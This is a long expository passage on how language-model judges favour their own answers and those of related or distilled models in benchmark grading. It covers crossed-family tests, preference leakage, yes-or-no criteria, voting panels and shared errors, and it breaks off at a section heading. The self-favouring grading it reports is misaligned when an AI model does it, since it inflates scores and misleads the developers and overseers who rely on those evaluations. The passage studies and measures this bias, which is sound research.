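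## Favour for relatives: a crossed test of four model families

Never letting a model grade its own answers would not be enough to prevent favouritism in a benchmark if judges also favoured other models from the same developer. The FACTS scores showed little sign of such a family preference, but three judges are too few to rule it out. *Who Judges Matters*, a September 2026 paper by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, tested for it directly.

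### Four families grade one another

The test used four families of open models: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. Each family had a large and a small model. The large models judged in the main run, and no judge saw its own text, so the small models presumably wrote the answers.

Each family answered 194 prompts from three existing benchmarks of open-ended requests. Four families make six pairings per prompt, and each of the four judges saw every pairing twice, with the order of the two answers swapped. That gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer earned one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss. Awuni and colleagues averaged the points over both orders, all prompts and all opponents to get each judge's support for each family. Support of 0.5 means that a family did as well as its opponents.

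### Why comparing candidates measures quality

The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620. A judge splits one point between the two families in each pairing, so its support for the four families always adds up to 2, and the other three got an average of (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460. The difference of 0.160 looks like strong favouritism. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004, which looks like no favouritism.

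But all four judges together rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The additive score model from the FACTS calculation shows what this does to the comparison. Leniency drops out, because every judge hands out the same number of points, which leaves

support = 0.5 + q + f

Here q is the candidate's quality, meaning how far its average support from all four judges lies above 0.5, and f is how much more than that average one particular judge gives it. A judge gives its own family 0.5 + q + f. Since its four scores add up to 2, the other families get an average of 0.5 − (q + f)/3, and

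own family − other families = 4/3 × (q + f)

This measure gives quality exactly as much weight as favour. Across the four families, it correlated at 0.95 with ability, which Awuni and colleagues estimated from wins and losses.

They therefore kept the candidate fixed and compared the judges. The four judges' departures from their own average must add up to zero, so the other three judges depart from it by −f/3 on average. They give the candidate 0.5 + q − f/3, and

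own judge − other judges = 4/3 × f

Subtracting the other three judges' score from that of a family's own judge removes the effect of answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three gave it 0.544, a lift of 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other three gave it 0.421, also a lift of 0.076. The two judges favoured their own families equally, but the first method hid this because Qwen wrote better answers.

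| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average for the other families | Other judges' average for this family | First method | Second method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

In the Alder and Birch table, comparing two judges on the same candidate confused favour with leniency, but here leniency has already dropped out.

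### How large the favour is

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 variants of the analysis, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The lift was positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

The four lifts are also less independent than they look, because support for one family comes at the expense of another. For example, the Llama judge could be neutral while each of the other three gives its own family 6 points too many and the remaining families 2 points too few. Those judges would then score Llama's answers 2 points lower than the Llama judge does, giving Llama a lift of 2 points. More than half of Llama's 3.4-point lift could therefore come from the other judges' bias.

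To check whether quality could still explain the result, Awuni and colleagues had three people with graduate training in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one person under rules they had set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a judge's support from several factors at once. Sharing a family with the model that wrote the answer added 0.370 to the log-odds without the human verdict in the regression and 0.382 with it, so quality differences that people could see did not account for the favour.

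The human check doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes, which are probably more common among related models. Human verdicts show how good an answer is, but not which judge is likely to be fooled by it.

A second run repeated the judging with the small models, but without the compression that the main run had used to save memory. The lift was almost identical, at 6.6 points. However, if the small models wrote the answers, they were grading their own text in this run, so it measured self-preference.

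### When the order decides

The judges also strongly favoured whichever answer came first. They chose it 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of the pairings they picked a different winner when the order changed.

Random error alone can't produce a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, it reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability r reverses its verdict with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is at least one half. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, the same rate as a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. The rates for Yi, Llama and Qwen were 53.4%, 47.3% and 42.1%.

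Showing each pair of answers in both orders keeps a judge's habit of picking the first answer from skewing the scores, but it also hides some family preference. Suppose the Gemma judge compares Gemma's answer with Yi's and picks whichever comes first. Each answer gets half a point, which is fair if the judge only followed the order. But the judge may also have slightly preferred Gemma's answer, too weakly to overcome the order, and the scores would not show it.

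Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 21.1 points when they used only the pairings with consistent verdicts. They don't treat this as a corrected figure, because the consistent pairings are a selected group and many more of them came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge. Judges that are less affected by order might well show a lift above 6.7 points, but these data aren't enough to estimate how far above.

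### How often the panel changes the winner

Awuni and colleagues used the combined verdicts of all four judges as a balanced reference. The outcome differed from it in 18.5% of pairings when the panel included a judge from the same family as one of the two candidates.

That figure includes more than family preference. Judges also differ in taste and in how much the order of the answers affects their choice, so changing the panel in any way would change some outcomes. The Gemma judge alone differed from the reference in 58.3% of pairings, mostly because it often chose the first answer. Removing one family from the full panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

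If one of three judges is a relative, averaging would reduce the 6.7-point bias to about 2.2 points. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 1.09 points when Awuni and colleagues retrieved the leaderboard in May 2026. Support and AlpacaEval's win rate are different quantities, but a 2.2-point bias could plausibly change the order of models with close scores.

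### Do judges favour text they can predict?

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, and it can do the same for a text that another model wrote. Perplexity summarizes how well it predicts the text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token of a text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it picked tokens to which it gave a high probability.

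In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025, first posted in 2024) proposed that self-preference is really a preference for predictable text. In their data, 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% when they preferred the rival's. This 52-point difference was the largest among eight judges. It probably overstates the bias, because people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. A single vote for the rival was more likely to be a mistake or reflect unusual taste, so a fair judge might have disagreed with it too.

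Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity for six open models. Four of them favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four treated their own answers about the same as other answers. This is good evidence for the explanation, but only in small models from 2023. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test it on the judge with the largest bias.

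Awuni and colleagues applied the idea to relatives. Their judges gave the tokens of a relative's answer a geometric mean probability of about one half, compared with about one quarter for an unrelated model's answer. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, sharing a family added 0.299 to the log-odds of support, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by 1.12.

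These results do not show that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Relatives may share ideas about what a good answer contains, which would make their answers both easier to predict and more convincing to one another. The coefficient would then fall even if predictability had no effect of its own. Adding another factor to a logistic regression can also change a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons. Awuni and colleagues make both points, and say that a real test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Their measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

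Other results suggest that predictability is at most part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own answers with other models' answers that the judges found equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, self-preference was still clear on programming tasks (1.48 on a scale where 1 means none) but very slight on health questions (1.03). In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in different languages, and its preferences correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity between the answers.

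The story-element experiment supports the same conclusion. Chae and colleagues found that each model's choices of story elements were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify, 50.7% of the time, which of ten models had made a selection. A judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but the researchers found no reliable self-preference after controlling for quality and severity. They count this as evidence against the familiarity explanation. However, a familiar choice of elements doesn't necessarily make the wording easier to predict.

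### Other judges, and judges that disfavour relatives

The four families in this test are open models, and none of them judged FACTS Grounding. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found self-preference in two of the models that did, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also tested for family preference. GPT and Claude judges scored their relatives higher than the human ratings predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

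Self-preference was small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about that far apart. The human ratings were a noisy standard, because the raters' average agreement beyond chance was only 0.28. But the GPT and Claude biases remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from judges outside the family. The absence of bias in Llama doesn't contradict the later test much, because Llama had the smallest lift there and part of it could have come from the other judges.

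Newer models can show much stronger family preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the medical study, has two models from each of four developers. A judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges of a family together ranked its answers 1.27 places higher than the six unrelated judges did. The researchers did not separate favour for oneself from favour for a relative, but these averages do so. If the unrelated judges are the baseline,

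own − relative/7 = 1.22

(own + relative)/2 = 1.27

The relative appears in the first equation because it is one of the seven other judges. Solving the two equations gives a favour of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its relative's. Excluding only the judge that wrote the answer would leave most of the favouritism.

But some judges mark their relatives down. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges on the same candidate, as the second method does. Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge gave its relative 2.8 points less than the other judges did. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, Qwen's lift was 7.6 points in favour of its relative.

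The direction of the favour can even change when the same judges are asked a different question. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports scores from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 for AI agents that explain how small parts of a neural network work. Each judge scored agents built on GPT and Gemini, so the subtraction for Alder and Birch applies. For description quality, the two bonuses together come to (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67) = −0.03, out of a possible 1. For explanation accuracy, they come to (0.73 − 0.85) − (0.67 − 0.90) = 0.11. Researchers therefore can't apply one benchmark's correction to another, even if the judges are the same.

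### Similar models from different companies

A developer's name may also be a poor guide to which models a judge will favour. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similarly 39 models behave by giving them 8,707 difficult multiple-choice questions and comparing their answers in pairs.

The similarity score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Two good models therefore don't count as similar merely because both are usually right; they must also make the same mistakes. The score uses the probability each model gives to every option, so choosing different wrong options counts as disagreement.

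The models then answered the same questions in free text, and nine judges marked the answers right or wrong without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because weak models are less accurate and less like a strong judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

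This favour can be large enough to reverse the order of two models. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Shared mistakes could explain this result at least as well as a preference for familiar prose, because models similar to the judge more often give the same wrong answers the judge would have given.

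### When models learn from each other's output

Models from different companies can become similar when one is trained on the other's answers, which is called distillation. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is one reason models in the same family resemble each other. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers.

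They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three teachers judged pairs of students on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. For each student, the leakage score compares its win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers in the pair:

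leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is, its average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%. The actual score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, so the gap between the two judges was about as large as in this example.

The students of GPT-4o and Llama, by contrast, had scores close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen). Every large score involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may give high marks to much the same style, in which case neither would tend to favour its own student.

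Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that produced the training data. The student models were Mistral models, and the judges came from the GPT and Gemini families.

| The student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
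| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

A student of the judge's student kept most of the advantage, although it was never trained on the judge's own answers. Models that only came from the same company as the judge had a much smaller advantage, and very little if they were from a different generation.

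The judges did not seem to recognize their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of this bias therefore seems to come from style, unlike the bias that comes from shared mistakes.

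The effect is larger in these experiments than in most commercial models, which learn from many sources. The leakage score fell as the teacher's answers made up less of the training data, but there was no share below which it disappeared. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between answers instead of from its answers.

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model learned from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect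 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June 2026 against Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

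Even if the accusations are correct, they don't show how much of any model's training data came from Claude, but they make it harder to tell which judges are neutral. A benchmark that removes the Claude judge when grading Claude models would normally keep it for Qwen and for Kimi, Moonshot's model. If those models learned a good deal from Claude, the judge may favour them too, and the benchmark's makers couldn't tell that from the models' names.

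## Yes-or-no criteria and a panel of five families

Even when benchmark makers can't tell which models a judge is related to, they can try to reduce favouritism by replacing a single grade with a list of yes-or-no criteria. A criterion such as "the answer contains no commas" seems to require no subjective judgement. In April 2026 Pombal and colleagues tested whether such criteria remove self-preference, and whether a vote of judges from five model families removes what is left.

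Twelve models served as both candidates and judges: three Gemma 3 models from Google, three Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, two Llama 4 models from Meta, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic. Two benchmarks supplied criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions about form, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to predict whether a candidate's code would pass each test.

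### Counting the failures that a judge lets through

A lenient judge passes many failed criteria no matter who wrote the answer. Pombal and colleagues therefore compare two rates:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failed criteria that the judge passes

The lower figure is an average over all candidates outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

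On IFEval, for example, Qwen 3 235B's answers failed 65 criteria. As a judge, Qwen passed 52 of them, or 80.0%. The nine models from other families failed 783 criteria in total, and Qwen passed an average of 61.7% of each model's failures. Its ratio is 80.0/61.7, or 1.30.

Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but the result was statistically significant for only two, Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B (1.08). Strong models fail few of these instructions, so their ratios are based on few cases. GPT-5 failed 32 instructions and, as a judge, marked 7 of those failures as passed, so its ratio of 1.47 has a wide interval, from 0.48 to 2.53.

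LiveCodeBench has many more failures. The table shows the largest judge from each family, plus GPT-oss-120B.

| Judge | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 | 95% |
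| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,629 of 2,095 (77.8%) | 57.9% | 1.34 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 926 of 1,772 (52.3%) | 50.9% | 1.03 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

### How an accurate judge gets a ratio of 20

GPT-5 has the highest ratio and is also the most accurate judge. It rarely passes another family's broken code, so the ratio has a very small denominator. If GPT-5 were a worse judge and passed another 5 percentage points of everyone's failures, including its own, the gap between the two rates would still be 36 points, but the ratio would fall to 43.0/6.9, or about 6.

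The opposite happens with very lenient judges. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures. The ratio was 1.03.

A ratio of 20 also changes the scores less than one might expect. GPT-5 wrongly passed itself on 128 tests and each unrelated model on an average of 25. The 103 extra passes add 1.8 percentage points to its score on a benchmark with 5,685 tests.

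Some of the gap probably arises because GPT-5 wrote the best code of the twelve, so its remaining mistakes tend to be hard to spot. As a judge, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests but only 20% of its own, and it would be odd for a judge to favour its relative more than itself. To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that GPT-5 and one similarly capable rival had both failed. GPT-5's ratio fell to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet as the rival and 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 209 and 247 tests, but both still indicate self-preference.

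That still doesn't show that GPT-5 favours its own code because it wrote it. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may find its own mistaken reasoning convincing, as in the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues. In a further test, the nine open models had to say whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those that they didn't. Judges may favour programs because they recognise them, but they may also be more likely to claim a program as their own because they agree with it.

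### Does the format help?

Pombal and colleagues also used the nine open models to compare yes-or-no criteria, an overall score and pairwise comparison on IFEval. They took pairs of answers in which one had met more of its criteria, and counted how often a judge gave the worse answer a win or a tie. Self-preference was far stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats, which were similar to each other. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. When judges overrated their own answers under separate criteria, they turned a loss into a tie in 88% to 98% of cases, and seldom into a win.

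Judges saw the same criteria in every format, and even the overall score was a count such as "2/3". The comparison is therefore a good argument against pairwise judging, but it doesn't show how much the criteria help.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* comes closer to testing that. Removing its judges' five criteria barely changed their average self-preference, which went from 1.22 places to 1.26. But those criteria were broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges' rankings did not have to follow their scores. Yang and colleagues had more success with broad qualities in their study of 20 models. They had four judges with strong self-preference choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, mostly because of one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat,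 whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three improved by less than a fifth on average.

### The vote of five families

Pombal and colleagues then formed a panel from the largest judge of each family and took a majority vote on every criterion. The table compares each member's ratio when judging alone with the panel's ratio for that member. The panel's ratio is the rate at which the vote passed that member's failures, divided by the rate at which it passed the failures of models outside that member's family.

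| Panel member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On IFEval, the ratio fell for three members and barely changed for two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, it fell significantly for four of the five. This would be expected, since a single member can affect the outcome only when the other four are tied.

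Much of GPT-5's 4.18 probably reflects how hard its mistakes are for any judge to spot, rather than self-preference that survived the vote. For the panel to pass a failed test, at least three of the five judges had to pass it, and only one of the five was GPT-5. The panel was unlikely to be biased against Gemma, one of its own members, so Gemma's 0.41 presumably reflects failures that were easier to see.

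The experiment also has no outside candidates, since all twelve were either judges on the panel or from the same family as a judge. The table therefore shows that voting evens out favouritism among the panel's families, but not how much of an advantage they keep over models from other families.

On IFEval, the panel's vote was at least as accurate as each of its members. Claude Sonnet alone was right 84% of the time, Maverick 88%, Gemma and Qwen 89%, and GPT-5 91%, so the panel gained about 7 points or more over Claude and possibly nothing over GPT-5. Even 91% is a modest score, because candidates failed only 1,030 of the 10,008 criteria and a judge that passed everything would have been right 90% of the time. The panel may not match its best member on LiveCodeBench, where three of the five judges were right only 65% to 79% of the time and could together outvote GPT-5 and Claude.

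### Good judges or different families?

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel reduces self-preference mainly by including high-quality judges, and to a lesser extent by including different families. Their analysis does not support this, because it measured a panel's self-preference as the average of its members' own ratios, without any vote. They listed all 2,497 panels of two to six judges that the twelve models could form, and used a regression to relate this average to the panel's size, its number of families and its members' average accuracy.

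The effects also run in the opposite direction. Panels with more accurate members had higher average ratios, by about 0.23 on IFEval and 1.8 on LiveCodeBench for every 10 points of accuracy. The small denominator is again the likely reason, since GPT-5 raises a panel's average accuracy and also brings a ratio of 20 into its average. Panels with more families also had slightly higher ratios on IFEval, with no clear difference on LiveCodeBench. To find out which panels work best, one would have to compute and measure each panel's vote.

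Self-preference is more likely on criteria where judges disagree. Removing the IFEval criteria on which the twelve judges agreed least reduced self-preference, and identifying those criteria requires no reference verdicts. However, this may also remove some of a benchmark's hardest criteria.

### Medical answers without an answer key

A program can't check medical advice as easily as commas or code, so Pombal and colleagues turned to HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth points, some of them negative, so an answer loses points for faults such as wordiness. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests medical benchmarks with planted errors, the recommended judge for HealthBench is a single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. For the newer HealthBench Professional, it is GPT-5.4.

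The reference verdict was the majority vote of five judges, with GPT-oss-120B taking GPT-5's place. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, as it missed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models. Difficulty seems to explain only part of this gap, since the ratio was still 1.38 when GPT-5 was compared with candidates of similar quality.

Several judges showed no self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, with an interval that includes 1. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it overlooked its own failures less often than other models'. Both had favoured their own code on LiveCodeBench. Yang and colleagues found a similar split between judges on general requests. In pairs of equally good answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer only 19% of the time. When neither answer was its own, it consistently chose a given one 42% of the time. Two Gemma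 3 models favoured themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-4B rated its own answers lower than judges from other families did.

For judges with ratios near 1, whether the ratio is above or below 1 can depend on the candidates it is measured against. When only candidates of similar quality were compared, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Over all twelve judges, the ratio also varied with length, from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 1.10 for the longest quarter.

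### What self-preference adds to a HealthBench score

To express the bias in points, Pombal and colleagues took each judge's score for a candidate, subtracted the reference score, and then subtracted that judge's average difference from the reference over all candidates. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

These bonuses partly reflect how lenient or strict the judges are, since lenient judges help weak candidates most and strict judges help strong ones, as in the FACTS scores. Qwen 3 4B, which is about as lenient as Gemma 3 4B but from a different family, also gave 4.1 extra points to Gemma. Claude Sonnet, which is even stricter than GPT-5, gave 1.9 extra points to GPT-5. Subtracting these points from the original bonuses leaves rough self-preference estimates of about 6.8 points for Gemma and 2.8 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is close to the average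 bonus in FACTS Grounding.

Claude Sonnet also gave itself 1.5 extra points, despite its ratio of 0.93. The two measures can disagree because the ratio counts only failures that a judge overlooks, while the score also reflects good work that the judge wrongly marks down. Since Claude gave GPT-5 slightly more than it gave itself, its 1.5 points are weak evidence of favouritism.

Switching judges can change a score by more than any of this. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a method for building medical models, used Gemma-4-31B as its HealthBench judge. With that judge, GPT-oss-120B scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1. It scored 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard subset but 6.4 points lower on another subset, so no single correction for the judge's severity could fix both.

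### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues next asked which kinds of criteria made judges overrate their own answers in particular. They fitted a logistic regression to 211,872 judgments from 400 of the conversations, allowing for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. Each figure is the factor by which a criterion's type multiplies the extra odds that a judge overrates an answer because it is the judge's own.

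| Type of criterion | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The estimate for communication is so uncertain that it may not be the worst category. Emergency referrals may do badly because whether to send someone to hospital is a matter of judgment. On negative criteria, overlooking a fault favours the answer, and judges overlooked faults slightly more often in their own answers. Criteria about factual accuracy had low ratios, but in the regression they did not clearly differ from criteria about completeness or following instructions. Long and short criteria did not clearly differ from each other either.

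### When the panel is also the reference

The HealthBench figures depend on a reference set by a majority vote of judges. Suppose an answer by GPT-oss-120B fails a criterion. Two judges mistakenly pass it, two correctly fail it, and GPT-oss-120B passes it because the answer is its own. The reference then records a pass, three votes to two. GPT-oss-120B's mistake is counted as a correct verdict, so the figures miss self-preference when it decides the vote.

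Pombal and colleagues checked how much this matters by leaving each judge's family out of the reference. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so a judge that had appeared unbiased now showed a clear bias. GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67 because the other model from its family no longer counted toward the reference. The other judges' ratios hardly changed. Claude Sonnet (0.94) and Maverick (0.70) still showed no self-preference, so that result did not come from having their own families in the reference.

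Even with a family left out, the remaining judges can be wrong. Pombal and colleagues compared large judges from the five families with physicians' verdicts, and the judges scored only 0.61 to 0.68 on a balanced F1 measure. In *When Rubrics Fail*, three strong judges from different families graded pairs of HealthBench answers in which one version contained planted errors. All three gave the same verdict, whether a win or a tie, in only 37.7% of pairs.

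Human verdicts avoid the problem, and at least one benchmark, *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), has them for long answers. Specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for multi-page reports and marked whether each report met them. A check with two more specialists per item found excellent agreement (kappa 0.91). The three models that wrote the reports were also among the judges tested. The table shows how much higher each judge's pass rate was than the specialists', in percentage points.

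| Judge | Reports by o3 | Reports by DeepSeek R1 | Reports by Grok 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3, high reasoning effort | **+2.0** | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | **−9.3** | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | **+1.8** |

Subtracting the average of the other figures from the average of the bold ones, as was done for FACTS Grounding, gives a bonus of 0.8 points. This is well below the estimates for GPT-5 and Gemma on HealthBench, although three judges are too few to show what is typical. The criteria may explain some of the difference, because many of them leave a judge little to interpret. The judge only has to check whether a report states a particular fact, such as that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a fund's credit rating.

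## Nine judges worth two votes: errors that judges share

A panel free of self-preference can still be wrong, because its judges may all make the same mistake. If three judges from three companies tend to be wrong about the same answers, their agreement on a verdict is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

### What the jury theorem promises

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose each of three voters is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so

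chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. Nine such voters reach 90%, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority verdict only 35% of the time.

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that there are exactly two options, that the voters are equally competent and better than chance, and that they vote independently. Independent judges can still agree often, since good judges usually reach the right verdict. But one judge's mistake must not change the probability that another judge is wrong about the same answer.

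The margin of the vote matters too. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. The benefit of a panel of three therefore comes from its unanimous verdicts, and shared errors make those less reliable.

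### Counting votes that overlap

If a judge passes an answer with probability p, the variance of its vote is p(1 − p). The average of k independent votes has a variance k times smaller. If every two votes have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this by adding up the variances and covariances. An independent panel with the same variance would need

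effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

All k votes count in full when r is 0, and together they are worth a single vote when r is 1. Adding judges never raises the total above 1/r votes. The statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for surveys, where neighbours tend to give similar answers.

In May 2026 Kohli applied it to language models, using the correlation between judges' errors for r. Kohli scored each judge 1 for every item it got wrong and 0 for every item it got right, correlated these scores for every pair of judges, and averaged the correlations.

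### Nine judges and a hundred people

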